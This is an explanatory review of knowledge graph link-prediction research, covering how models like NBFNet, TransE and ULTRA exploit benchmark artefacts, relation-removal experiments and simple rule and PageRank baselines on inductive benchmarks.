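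Anil and colleagues also tried using AnyBURL only to divide the candidates into those that at least one rule predicted and those that none did. They ranked each group with NBFNet and put the predicted group first. The resulting MRR was higher than NBFNet's own on all 12 datasets, by 0.014 to 0.064. They take this as a sign that NBFNet tends to learn accidental correlations, which the division partly corrects.

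### Negative patterns

A model can also improve a correct answer's rank by lowering the scores of wrong ones. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues found in *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) that this explains much of the lead NBFNet and its successor A\*Net have over rules. Their rule-based system learned a weight for each AnyBURL rule and added the weights up, so it could already combine weak clues.

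Betz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial graph of 100 students, each of whom follows one other student in a ring. They removed the fact that Bobby follows Anna and asked the models who follows Anna. The graph contains no positive evidence for Bobby, and the only clue is that everyone else already follows someone. The rule-based system and ComplEx did no better than chance, with an MRR of about 0.02, while NBFNet ranked Bobby first every time. When the researchers made Bobby follow another student and retrained the graph neural networks, the networks' scores fell sharply.

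The same pattern occurs in WN18RR. In its training set, no word sense has more than one hypernym. If the question is which word has "colour" as its hypernym, a model can rule out any word that already has another hypernym. On these questions, the rule-based system had an MRR of 0.129 and NBFNet had 0.274. This difference accounts for more than 60% of NBFNet's overall lead.

To check that NBFNet was using the pattern, Betz and colleagues gave each correct answer a false extra hypernym before asking the question. NBFNet's MRR on these questions fell from 0.274 to 0.088, but only to 0.227 when they added a random link of another kind instead. They then gave the rule-based system a feature that recorded whether a candidate already had a hypernym, and its MRR on these questions rose from 0.129 to 0.238.

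On FB15k-237, the pattern comes from Toutanova and Chen's filter against direct links, which means that any candidate the training set links directly to the entity in the question must be wrong. In 2018, Meilicke's group pointed out that this is unrealistic, because if a test question asked who murdered John, the answer could never be his wife, brother or boss. They found that AMIE's Hits@10 rose by about two percentage points when they removed all its one-step rules.

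NBFNet and A\*Net learn this pattern through an optional training setting that hides all other direct links between two entities when the model trains on a fact connecting them. True facts therefore never appear in training alongside another direct link between their entities, and the model learns to penalise such links. The published configurations turn this setting on for FB15k-237 and off for WN18RR.

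Betz and colleagues tested the setting by adding a random link between the entity in each question and the correct answer. With the setting on, NBFNet's MRR fell from 0.416 to 0.287, even though the new link pointed to the answer. With the setting off, it rose from 0.371 to 0.454. They also applied the pattern directly by deleting every candidate already linked to the entity in the question.

| System on FB15k-237 | MRR | MRR after deleting linked candidates |
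|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.360 | 0.385 |
| NBFNet, setting off | 0.371 | 0.415 |
| NBFNet, setting on | 0.416 | 0.417 |

The setting can also make a model worse at learning sensible rules. In another artificial graph, a professor had answered students who asked questions. Anna had asked one and Bernd had not, so the model should have predicted that the professor answered Anna. NBFNet always ranked Anna first with the setting off, but ranked Bernd above her in all ten runs with it on.

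Betz and colleagues estimate that the two patterns explain about half of the lead over rules. On FB15k-237, deleting linked candidates closed 0.025 of the rule-based system's 0.056 deficit. On WN18RR, the hypernym feature closed 0.021 of a 0.047 deficit, and similar features for other relations raised this gain to 0.030. The rest of the lead is unexplained, and other negative patterns could account for some of it.

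Having only one hypernym is a regularity of the relation, at least as WN18RR records it, so a model that uses this pattern has learned something about how the relation behaves. The FB15k-237 pattern, however, is an artefact of the test and would mislead anyone who used the model to find real missing facts.

### What a baseline comparison can prove

If a simple predictor matches a complex model, the benchmark does not require anything that the simple predictor lacks. The complex model may still work differently. In the 2018 comparison on FB15k-237, TransE and RuleN had similar Hits@10 scores (43.0% and 42.0%), but RuleN was ahead by 11 percentage points on the questions that two-step rules covered, and TransE was ahead on the rest. To find out how a system reaches its answers, researchers need to change the evidence, for example by removing the facts about Fisher or adding a false hypernym.

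The meaning of a tie also depends on the baseline. A tie with popularity ranking is no evidence that a model uses the entity in the question. AnyBURL uses the names of relations and can learn symmetry, inversion and composition, so a model that ties with it could have learned how relations behave. However, frequency rules and chance associations may account for part of AnyBURL's score.

A model's lead over a baseline is evidence that the model uses something the baseline does not, but does not show what. Readers could have mistaken NBFNet's lead on FB15k-237 for better reasoning about relations until Betz and colleagues gave the rule-based predictor the same information about direct links.

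## Experiments that remove or freeze the relations

A model that ranks answers by what the relations mean should do much worse when it can't distinguish them. In 2021 Douglas and colleagues tested this on ogbl-wikikg2, the Wikidata benchmark with 2.5 million entities. They replaced the names of all 535 relations with a single label and retrained TransE, and its MRR fell only from about 0.43 to 0.36. When they instead kept the names but froze the relation vectors at their random starting values, the MRR hardly changed. Neither result means that relations are irrelevant, because the test was unusually easy and entity vectors can make up for frozen relation vectors.

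### Three ways to learn and how to disable them

Douglas and colleagues turn the three things that a model might draw on (answer frequencies, bare connectivity and motifs) into three learning mechanisms:

- **Unstructured statistical learning** uses only frequencies, as popularity ranking does. A more elaborate version sorts heads, relations and tails into a small number of classes and learns which classes go together, such as people, nationality and countries.
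- **Network learning** uses only connectivity, including the direction of links, degrees and distances.
- **Motif learning** uses motifs, or small labelled pieces of graph, with up to a fixed number of entities. This is their version of learning rules, although a motif such as a triangle does not specify which of its links is the conclusion.

The definitions suggest experiments that should disable some mechanisms and leave others largely intact.

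| Intervention | Should disable | Should mostly leave |
|---|---|---|
| Give all relations the same label | motifs, and statistics about particular relations | network learning |
| Freeze relation vectors at random values | most motif learning | network learning and statistics |
| Add random links under new relation names | network learning | statistics and motifs |
| Ignore the entity in the question | network and motif learning | statistics |

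For the last of these, they built a learned version of popularity ranking called RE. It scores a candidate tail by the dot product of the tail's vector and the relation's vector, so the head does not affect the score.

A single model can combine several mechanisms. Trouillon and colleagues expand TransE's formula in a way that makes this visible. With straight-line distance, the squared miss is

‖h + r − t‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖r‖² + ‖t‖² + 2h·r − 2h·t − 2r·t

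If all entity vectors have the same length, TransE ranks the candidates for a given question by h·t + r·t, because the other terms in its score are the same for every candidate. h·t measures how near the candidate is to the entity in the question, whatever the relation. r·t measures how well the candidate suits the relation, whatever the entity, and has the same form as RE's score. No term combines all three vectors. TransE can therefore rank well by keeping linked entities close together and moving common answers towards the relation's vector, even if no relation vector equals the sum of two others.

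### Triangles with a known rule

Douglas and colleagues tested whether models can learn motifs at all by building graphs around a rule they chose. The simplest graph has 10,000 entities, most of them in 2,499 separate triangles. In each triangle, relation 1 links A to B, relation 2 links B to C, and relation 3 links A to C. The researchers trained TransE on a random 80% of these links and tested it on the rest, with 500 random wrong candidates for each question.

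Even a perfect model cannot answer every question. To infer that relation 3 links A to C, it needs the triangle's other two links. Each is in the training set with probability 0.8, so both are there with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If either is missing, no path joins A to C, and guessing at random among 501 candidates gives an average reciprocal rank of only about 0.01. The highest expected MRR is therefore about 0.64.

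The other graphs add random links to the training set under the same relation names. The noisiest graph also has a second kind of triangle and some relations that contain only noise. The table compares ordinary TransE with a version whose relation vectors stay at their random starting values. "Misfit" is the length of r₁ + r₂ − r₃ divided by the average length of a relation vector. It is zero when r₁ + r₂ = r₃, as composition requires, and about 1.73 (√3) for unrelated vectors of equal length.

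| Random links per triangle link | TransE: MRR | misfit | Frozen TransE: MRR | misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.78 |
| more than 20 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.65 |

On the clean graph, ordinary TransE learned the composition almost exactly. Frozen TransE scored only 0.04 less, even though its vectors did not satisfy the equation at all. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the frozen model relied on network learning.

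Suppose the frozen model fits the two training links exactly, so that B = A + r₁ and C = A + r₁ + r₂. For the question about relation 3, the model looks for the entity nearest to A + r₃. The distance from that point to C is the length of r₁ + r₂ − r₃, and C will still rank first if everything else in the list is farther from that point. No link joins one triangle to another, so training can keep the triangles well apart.

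However, A and B lie closer to the target than C does. If the three relation vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the target is 1 away from A, 1.41 from B and 1.73 from C. The frozen model should therefore rank C third. The test rarely reveals this mistake, because A and B each have only a 5% chance of being in a random sample of 500 from 10,000 entities. On these assumptions, the frozen model should score about 0.61 with sampled candidates, close to the 0.58 it got, but only about 0.21 if it ranked every entity.

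Learned relation vectors make a larger difference when random links pull the triangles together. Ordinary TransE scored nearly twice as high as the frozen version with three random links for every triangle link, and three times as high with the most noise. Douglas and colleagues conclude that TransE learned the motifs "quite well" in all four graphs, but that is too generous for the noisiest one, where the misfit was 0.95, more than half that of the random vectors.

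They also tried putting all the noise under a fourth relation name. The misfit stayed small however much noise they added, so the model was still learning the composition. But Hits@1 began to fall once there were about half as many random links as entities. At about that level of noise, the random links joined a large share of the entities into one connected cluster. That cluster may be hard to arrange in space, or the extra links may create misleading short paths. TransE therefore gave wrong answers even though it had learned the right relation vectors, while the frozen model had shown that the reverse can also happen.

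### Why the Wikidata test was so easy

On ogbl-wikikg2, too, the test compares each correct answer with 500 random candidates. Few of these candidate lists contain a second language, so a question about the languages a person speaks is easy for any model that ranks languages above other entities. But a relation-blind model receives no input indicating that the answer should be a language.

The list helps a relation-blind model because it also leaves out nearly everything else near the person. Suppose the question is which language Marie Curie spoke, and the expected answer is French. A relation-blind model should have trouble distinguishing French from Warsaw or Pierre Curie, since she has links to all of them. But an average entity in this graph has 12 neighbours, and a random list has about a 12 × 500 / 2,500,000, or 0.24%, chance of containing any of them. The model only has to score French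 as a more likely neighbour than 500 entities that mostly have nothing to do with her.

Douglas and colleagues therefore made a harder test. They drew half of the wrong candidates at random and the other half in proportion to how often each entity is an answer for the relation in the question, so a question that asks for a language now has many languages among its wrong candidates.

| TransE on ogbl-wikikg2 | MRR, random candidates | MRR, harder candidates |
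|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Relation vectors frozen | almost the same | 0.09 |
| All relations given one label | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Deleting the labels lowered the score by 0.07 in both tests, which was a sixth of the score in the easy test and about half in the harder one. The random candidates in the easy test had raised the scores with and without labels by about 0.30, which made the loss look minor.

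The harder lists still do not test for the most obvious relation-blind mistake, which is to choose an entity linked to the person by a different relation. They contain other languages, but are no more likely than before to contain Warsaw or Pierre. Adding the person's other neighbours to the lists would probably widen the gap further.

### Differences between graphs and models

The same experiment gave very different results on other graphs. The table shows the MRR with the harder candidates, along with the average number of triangles that contain each test fact. WN11 is another graph drawn from WordNet.

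| Graph | Triangles per test fact | RE | TransE | TransE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 25.6 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| FB15k-237 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ogbl-wikikg2 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| WN11 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| WN18 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

On ogbl-wikikg2, TransE scored no higher than RE, which ignores the entity in the question. TransE had shown little sign of learning rules there, so it had little rule learning to lose when the labels were deleted. Without labels, PairRE, a newer model with separate relation vectors for the head and the tail, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on this benchmark, while DistMult rose from 0.11 to 0.14. The loss in the original experiment was therefore small partly because the experiment used TransE.

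FB15k-237 provides much better evidence that models use relations. All five embedding models that Douglas and colleagues tested scored between 0.38 and 0.42 with relation labels and between 0.12 and 0.14 without them. RE, which uses the labels but not the entity, scored 0.18. So neither the relation alone nor the unlabelled graph alone accounts for half of the full score.

Deleting the labels also prevents a model from learning which answers are common for a relation and which types of entity it joins, so the lost 0.25 did not necessarily come from rules. RE's score shows that this information is useful even without rules. To isolate motif learning, an experiment would have to preserve the answer frequencies and entity types while breaking the patterns among relations.

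Removing the relation labels from WN18 barely changed some models' scores. ComplEx and DistMult both scored 0.96 with labels and 0.93 without. Most WN18 test facts have a reversed copy in the training set, so a model can find the answer by looking for a direct link, whatever its label. RotatE's score rose from 0.66 to 0.85 without labels, perhaps because a single relation is easier to fit than 18.

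The noise experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers added twice as many random links to FB15k-237 as it had training facts, all under new relation names. TransE's score barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.38, while ComplEx's fell from 0.42 to 0.14 and RotatE's from 0.39 to 0.16. Douglas and colleagues take ComplEx's general sensitivity to noise as a sign that it relies more on network learning. But ComplEx's score fell below the 0.18 of RE, which uses no network information. The noise must therefore have damaged more than network learning, possibly because the model used much of its capacity to memorise random facts.

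### Side effects of deleting labels

Deleting labels can also change which candidates the filter removes. In the Curie family graph, a relation-blind predictor cannot choose between Irène and Paris as the answer to (Frédéric, married to, ?). Once all relations have the same label, Paris also counts as a known correct answer because Frédéric was born there. The filter therefore removes Paris and Irène ranks first, which hides the mistake the experiment was meant to expose.

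Douglas and colleagues relabelled both the training and the test data, but they don't specify whether they filtered candidates using the original or the relabelled version. On ogbl-wikikg2 the choice would make little difference, because the random candidates almost never include a neighbour. On FB15k-237, an average entity has 37 links and the graph has about 14,500 entities, so 500 random candidates include about one neighbour. That neighbour is always a wrong answer, because the benchmark excludes test pairs that are directly linked in the training set. Betz and colleagues raised NBFNet's MRR just by deleting such candidates. If the filter used the relabelled data, the relation-blind score of 0.14 is too high and the labels matter more than the experiment suggests.

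Relabelling can also put test facts into the training data. FB15k has two relations for footballers' positions. If one links a player to a position in the training set and the other links the same pair in the test set, removing the labels makes the two facts the same triple. This cannot happen on FB15k-237, but it is common on FB15k, where DistMult still scored 0.51 without labels.

A TransE model retrained without relation labels is a new model. Its score shows how well TransE can do with connectivity alone, but the original model may have answered the same questions in another way.

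### How entity vectors adapt to frozen relations

A relation's vector still identifies the relation when it is frozen during training. In 500 dimensions, the size used for ogbl-wikikg2, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so each relation has its own direction. Training can move the vectors for languages in the direction for "languages spoken" and those for countries in the direction for "nationality". This raises the term r·t for suitable answers just as well as moving the relation's vector would. The model can still learn types and answer frequencies, which may be why freezing hurt performance less than deleting the labels did.

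Freezing might also cause losses unrelated to rules. For example, Douglas and colleagues warn that the random starting values may be unsuitable. A large loss therefore does not prove that a model had learned rules, and a model may still have used learned relations even if the loss is small.

Graph neural networks provide direct evidence of this kind of adaptation. In *Learning through structure*, Caceres Chian, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) wanted a network simple enough for chips modelled on the brain. They used Schlichtkrull and colleagues' R-GCN, in which each relation has a matrix that transforms messages between neighbours. They froze these matrices at random values but still trained the entities' starting vectors and the relation vectors of a TransE formula that scored the results.

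On FB15k-237, the frozen network reached an MRR of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the fully trained one and 0.24 for TransE without a network. The frozen network depended on a "self-loop", which passes each entity's own vector into the result. Without it, the frozen network scored only 0.14 and the trained one 0.21. Random matrices therefore did little harm as long as each entity had a vector of its own that could adapt to them. Since plain TransE did almost as well, the experiment shows little about what the matrices contribute, whether trained or random.

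### Random weights throughout the network

Degraeve, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022), in *R-GCN*, also froze the entities' starting vectors, so training could not change any part of the message-passing network. On FB15k-237, their random network had an MRR of 0.238, compared with the published score of 0.248 for the trained version. They concluded that passing messages between neighbours matters more than the trained weights.

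The comparison is less even than these scores suggest. The random network produced vectors with 32,000 dimensions, while the trained one used 500. The researchers compressed the random network's vectors to 8,192 dimensions, then trained a three-layer network on them together with a DistMult formula, which has a learned vector for each relation. So the system as a whole still learned about relations. The random matrices also differ from one relation to another, so a message passed through "born in" affects the resulting vector differently from one passed through "married to". With enough dimensions, a trained network can learn to detect these differences.

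Both scores are also close to the 0.236 that *CoDEx* reports for popularity ranking on FB15k-237. Neither version had to learn much about relations to score this well, so their tie is weak evidence about what a better model needs.

Degraeve and colleagues also used the vectors to classify entities, and training sometimes helped. On a graph called AM, the trained network classified 89.0% of entities correctly and the random one 84.7%. The trained network had given some relations much smaller weights than others. When the researchers removed those relations and the entities with few links, the random network reached 91.3%. On this graph, training seems to have helped mainly by finding which relations to ignore, which is useful but much less than learning how relations combine.

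Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, removed the stored vector for each relation but let the model use information about which facts share a relation. Each fact becomes a node linked to its head, its tail and an unnamed node for its relation. Facts with the same relation link to the same relation node. To represent a question, the model marks the known entity and the relation's node.

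Pradel trained a standard graph neural network on one such graph of 4,245 facts and tested it on 40 others. Its average MRR was 0.356, compared with 0.373 for ULTRA, a knowledge graph foundation model. *Flock* (2025) also hides the identities of relations and reports leading results on 54 graphs. A model can thus rank well without a learned vector for each relation. Pradel's network and Flock both keep the information about which facts share a relation, so these results do not show that a model could rank well without it.

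### Relation vectors without fitted entities

If entity vectors can adapt to random relation vectors, a trained relation vector may not contain a rule by itself. Trouillon and colleagues tested this in 2017 with five invented families of 23 people each and 17 kinds of relationship. Four of these (mother, father, son and daughter) are enough to work out the other 13, such as uncle and grandmother.

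The models trained on all the facts about four of the families. For the fifth, they received all the facts about the four basic relationships and a varying share of the facts about the other relationships. When that share was 10%, RESCAL still reached an average precision of at least 0.9 out of 1. When it was zero, all the models failed, although a program with the right rules would have made no mistakes.

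Trouillon and colleagues trace the failure to how the models store information. No fact joins people from different families, so the families share only the relation vectors. Training fits the fifth family's vectors to the facts about its mothers, fathers, sons and daughters. Many arrangements of the vectors fit those facts, but only some also give the right answers about grandmothers. More families with complete facts would not help, because they would not constrain the fifth family's vectors.

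In the experiment by Douglas's group, TransE carried a rule from one triangle to another, even though no links connected the triangles. But each relation in the triangles joined one entity to only one other. TransE cannot exactly represent family relations in which a mother has several children or cousins are cousins of each other. RESCAL and TransE held up better than the other models on the fifth family. RESCAL probably did so because its relation matrices hold more numbers than a vector and so share more information between families.

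The same researchers' tests on single logical properties also suggest that detailed relation representations can help when data are scarce. When the models trained on five artificial relations together, ComplEx was the most reliable with at least 20% of the facts. RESCAL did best with 10%, as long as its vectors had no more than 30 dimensions; with more, it tended to overfit. Transitive relations are an easier test than they may sound. In separate tests with 80% of the data, transitivity made a relation so regular that nearly every model able to represent its direction learned it perfectly with few dimensions.

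### Removing relations from models that read text

Some models use text descriptions of entities and relations as well as the graph. In *Fast-and-Frugal Text-Graph Transformers are Effective Link Predictors*, Coman, Moens and colleagues (2024) removed relation information from such a model in stages. The model reads the text for an entity and its immediate neighbours, then scores triples with TransE's formula. They used versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237 whose test questions involve new entities. Each row of the table shows the model from the row above with one more feature removed.

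| Feature removed | MRR, WN18RR | MRR, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 0.316 |
| Relation labels on links to neighbours | 0.733 | 0.306 |
| Markers that separate the entity from its neighbours | 0.677 | 0.298 |
| The neighbours | 0.480 | 0.251 |
| The question's relation, from the text read with the entity | 0.342 | 0.239 |

The neighbours mattered a great deal, but the labels on their links made almost no difference. This may be because the text makes many labels redundant. If one neighbour is described as a city and another as a film, the model can often infer how each relates to a person.

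The relation in the question mattered more, at least on WN18RR, where removing it lowered the score by 0.138. Even then, the model still used the relation, because the TransE formula added a vector for it. TheSize of these drops also depends on the order of removal. With the neighbours already removed, the model had less other information, so the question's relation may have mattered more than it would have in the full model.

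Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with Entity Neighborhood and Relation Context*, reports a similarly small effect. Removing the extra context about relations from a text-based model lowered its MRR on Wikidata5M from 0.386 to 0.375. The question still included the relation's name, so this experiment tested only the value of the extra context.

A drug-interaction model gave the opposite result. *A Multi-Scale Graph Neural Process with Cross-Drug Co-Attention for Drug-Drug Interactions Prediction* (2025) removed the whole module that represents types of interaction. The model's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every type equally, stayed below 0.01 on one dataset and peaked at about 0.08 on another. A model that cannot tell the types apart will almost certainly score poorly on this measure. The result therefore shows that the model depended on the module, but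 not that it had learned how the interactions relate to one another.

Coman and colleagues also removed whole relations from the training data, starting with the rarest, until 10% of the training links were gone. They then tested the model on questions about the removed relations. The model still had access to those relations' descriptions. The table shows the MRR on these questions for the smallest version of the model.

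| Dataset | Relations in training | Relations missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.585 | 0.108 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.282 | 0.050 |
| Wikidata5M | 0.726 | 0.401 |

All of these scores are far above chance, so the descriptions helped. But most of what the model had learned about a relation evidently came from example facts. The model did best on Wikidata5M, and Coman's group attribute this to the dataset's fuller descriptions of relations.

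Names can still help a model make predictions on an unfamiliar graph. *SEMMA* (2025) gave a foundation model word embeddings of the relations' names, and the model outperformed ULTRA, which uses only structure, on a collection of 54 graphs. *Relational Transformer* (2025) shuffled the names of tables and columns in databases, which made predictions worse on databases the model had not trained on. After the model trained further on the target database with the shuffled names, the shuffling had little effect on its classification accuracy.

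## Tests on graphs with new entities and relations

Embedding models can only make predictions about entities in their training data, but NBFNet and some other graph neural networks can also make predictions on a graph of new entities. High ranks on such a graph seem to be much better evidence of relational knowledge, because a model cannot have memorised facts about people and countries it was not trained on, or learned which of those countries are common answers. It could still apply the rule that people tend to have the nationality of the country they were born in, since that rule does not depend on any particular person or country.

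The weak point in this argument is that the model receives the new graph's known facts along with the questions. A high score may come from answer frequencies and distances between entities in those facts instead of anything the model learned earlier.

### How researchers make inductive benchmarks

Researchers call a test inductive if its entities are new, and transductive if they also appear in training. Nearly all inductive benchmarks are pieces of older transductive ones. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe the usual procedure:

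1. Choose a few entities at random from a graph such as FB15k-237.
2. Collect the entities within two steps of each one, adding at most 50 per step. The facts among them form the training graph.
3. Remove this part from the original graph and repeat the process on the rest. The result is the target graph, which shares no entities with the training graph.
4. Hold out some of the target graph's facts as test questions. The model can use the others when it answers.

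The most common benchmarks are four versions each of FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, called v1 to v4. In these, the training and target graphs use the same relations. In other benchmarks, some or all of the target graph's relations are new too. Target graphs can be very small. The one in FB15k-237 v1 has 1,093 entities and 1,993 known facts.

Early studies ranked each correct answer against only 50 random candidates. Anil and colleagues show that this inflates scores. On FB15k-237 v4, AnyBURL had a Hits@10 of 85% against 50 candidates and 48% against all possible candidates. They also found that some groups had tuned their models or counted test questions differently, so many published scores are not comparable.

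### How ULTRA scores links without relation names

NBFNet still learns a vector for each relation, so it can't handle relations that are missing from its training data. In *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction with ULTRA, a knowledge graph foundation model. After training once on several graphs, ULTRA can make predictions on others with entirely different entities and relations.

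ULTRA first builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations. Two relations are linked if they share an entity, and the link's type depends on whether that entity is a head or a tail in each relation. The Curie family graph has examples of all four types.

| Type of link | Example | Shared entity |
|---|---|---|
| tail to head | born in → city in | Warsaw |
| head to tail | city in → born in | Warsaw |
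| head to head | born in → nationality | Marie Curie |
| tail to tail | city in → nationality | France |

For a question about a person's nationality, ULTRA uses a graph in which each node is a relation. It gives the "nationality" node a vector of ones and every other node a vector of zeros, then passes messages through the graph to give each relation a vector describing its position relative to "nationality". It then runs a version of NBFNet on the original graph, starting from the person and using these vectors for the relations.

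Renaming the relations would not affect this process. But the arrangement of "born in", "city in" and "nationality" may resemble an arrangement in one of the training graphs. If paths of that kind often led to the right answer in the training graph, ULTRA can favour them in the new one. Knowledge about relations could transfer this way between graphs that share no relations.

Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-M. On 40 other graphs, its average MRR without further training was 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the best published models, each trained for its particular graph. ULTRA scored higher on the 27 inductive graphs (0.435 against 0.342) but lower on the 13 transductive ones (0.312 against 0.348).

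To test the graph of relations, Galkin and colleagues merged its four types of link into one. The average MRR over 54 graphs fell from 0.366 to 0.316. When they also stopped marking the question's relation and switched to another kind of network, the average fell to 0.199. So ULTRA depends on how the relations are arranged. However, the model also uses the marking to identify which links in the original graph belong to the question's relation. A model needs this information even to find the most common answers, so the drop to 0.199 is not specific evidence of learned rules.

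### A relation-blind shortcut

Shomer and colleagues tested a predictor that learns nothing and ignores relations altogether. Personalized PageRank imagines a walker who starts at the entity in the question and follows links at random in either direction. At each step the walker has a probability α of jumping back to the start. The score of a candidate t is

α × [p₀(t) + (1 − α)p₁(t) + (1 − α)²p₂(t) + …],

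where pₖ(t) is the probability that an ordinary random walk from the start is at t after k steps. Longer walks count for less: with α at 0.15, the weight in the brackets is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five. Nearby entities with many routes to the start therefore score highest. In the Curie family graph, PageRank gives the same scores whether the question is whom Frédéric married, where he was born or what nationality he had.

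The table compares its Hits@10 with that of the best trained models. Each inductive row is an average over four versions.

| Benchmark | New in the target graph | PageRank | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | nothing | 2.7% | 66.6% |
| FB15k-237, inductive | entities | 42.7% | about 66% |
| FB15k-237, inductive | entities and relations | 21.4% | 29.6% |
| WN18RR | nothing | 46.2% | 59.9% |
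| WN18RR, inductive | entities | 66.0% | about 74% |

Shomer and colleagues trace the rise to how the benchmarks are cut. For each graph, they measured the distance from the question's entity to the right answer and to the wrong ones. On average, the wrong answers are 0.46 steps farther away than the right one in FB15k-237, and 2.42 steps farther in the versions with new entities and relations. Across 25 datasets, the correlation between this difference and PageRank's Hits@10 was 0.87. Cutting a graph removes links, which lengthens the routes to wrong answers. Right answers tend to have several short routes to the question's entity, so they usually stay close when some of those routes disappear.

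Another cause is probably Toutanova and Chen's filter, which removed test facts from FB15k-237 if their two entities were directly linked in the training data. An entity's direct neighbours are therefore wrong answers, but PageRank favours them most, so they can easily fill the top ten. The inductive versions hold out new test facts, and in some of these the right answer is a direct neighbour again. The score of 2.7% therefore understates how much distance helps with prediction on an ordinary graph.

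Adjusting the usual procedure did not solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues varied the number of starting entities and the limits on neighbours, but PageRank's average Hits@10 never fell below 16.6%. Getting it that low required a training graph of about 7,600 facts, compared with about 92,000 under the usual settings.

They therefore built new benchmarks with algorithms that divide a graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between, because separating such clusters breaks fewer routes. PageRank's average Hits@10 fell from 66.0% to 45.1% on inductive versions of WN18RR, and from 21.4% to 10.8% on versions of FB15k-237 with new relations, but it still reached 66.2% on one of the two new WN18RR graphs.

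ULTRA did very well on the repaired benchmarks with new relations. On the two built from FB15k-237, its Hits@10 was 69.6% and 64.5%, while no model trained on the benchmarks' own training graphs exceeded 33.3%. Shomer and colleagues had retrained ULTRA without FB15k-237, so it had not seen the answers. They concluded that ULTRA generalises to new relations much better than other models.

### Counting in the target graph

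*A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, 2026) showed that cutting up a graph makes answer frequencies more lopsided, in addition to changing distances. In the paper's example, the "profession" relation in FB15k-237, if a profession is not among the entities selected for the target graph, every fact that gives it as someone's profession disappears, even if the people remain. The few professions that remain account for most of the answers.

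| Graph | Most common profession | Its share of profession facts | MRR of popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FB15k-237 | actor | 20.7% | 0.432 |
| v1 | singer-songwriter | 38.4% | 0.583 |
| v2 | musician | 35.0% | 0.482 |
| v3 | actor | 66.2% | 0.848 |
| v4 | film producer | 36.9% | 0.669 |

Meilicke and colleagues then restricted AnyBURL, the rule learner, to four kinds of rule. It learned them from the known facts of the target graph alone, without using any other graph. These examples come from v3:

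| Pattern | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A common answer | Anyone's profession is actor | 66.2% |
| The entity has a certain relation | If someone made a film, that person's profession is film director | 33.3% |
| The entity has a certain relation to a particular entity | If someone won a certain visual-effects award, that person's film role is makeup artist | 26.3% |
| The two entities already have a direct link | If Y is a friend of X, X is a friend of Y | 66.6% |

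As usual with AnyBURL, the strongest rule determines a candidate's score. No rule uses more than one known fact about the entity in the question, so the baseline cannot combine a person's birthplace with the country that place is in. Learning the rules and answering the questions took less than six minutes per benchmark on an office laptop. The baseline ranked all entities because Meilicke and colleagues consider results from sampled candidates unreliable. They cite, among other work, *Reevaluation of inductive link prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024).

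The comparison covers 27 benchmarks, and the table gives the average MRR for each group. ILPC is a newer and larger benchmark. The ULTRA scores are for the pretrained model without further training.

| Source of the benchmarks | Number | Baseline | ULTRA | Best earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, new entities | 4 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.640 |
| FB15k-237, new entities | 4 | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.477 |
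| NELL-995, new entities | 4 | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.464 |
| ILPC, new entities | 2 | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| FB15k-237, new relations too | 4 | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.166 |
| Wikidata, new relations too | 4 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.152 |
| NELL-995, new relations too | 5 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.291 |
| All | 27 | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.342 |

ULTRA led on 17 of the 27, but its average lead was less than 0.01. Meilicke and colleagues conclude that current results are not enough evidence that models transfer relational knowledge. To the possible objection that an inductive model should not learn from the target graph, they reply that every inductive method uses that graph when it makes predictions.

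However, the baseline does use relation labels within the target graph, and its last pattern can detect symmetry and inversion. The near-tie therefore shows that a predictor can roughly match ULTRA's average score without combining facts into longer paths or using information from other graphs, but not that it can do so without using relations.

The WN18RR row is better evidence of transfer. The best earlier models had trained on another piece of the same graph, with the same relations, and they beat the baseline by 0.08, so they had evidently learned something useful that one-step counts don't capture. Part of what they learned may be that a word sense has only one hypernym, a pattern NBFNet is known to learn.

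Anil and colleagues also used AnyBURL, but learned the rules from the training graph. Their results allow a rough comparison between such rules and counts made in the target graph. The rules could combine up to four facts but could not name particular entities, since the training graph's entities would not appear in the target graph. On the four FB15k-237 versions with new entities, the rules reached an average MRR of 0.362, compared with 0.487 for the one-step baseline. The baseline beat the rules alone on all 12 benchmarks that the two studies share. AnyBURL had only ten seconds to learn the longer rules, so a longer run might narrow the gap. Using a small network to combine the rules also helped, and this network beat the baseline on all four WN18RR versions.

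The repaired benchmarks were not much harder for the one-step baseline. Researchers at the University of Mannheim tested it on seven of the graphs that Shomer and colleagues made. The table compares the baseline's Hits@10 with that of ULTRA, popularity ranking and the best model trained on the accompanying training graph.

| Repaired graph | ULTRA | Baseline | Popularity ranking | Best trained model |
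|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, first | 71.9% | 66.6% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| WN18RR, second | 38.8% | 43.0% | 21.1% | 29.4% |
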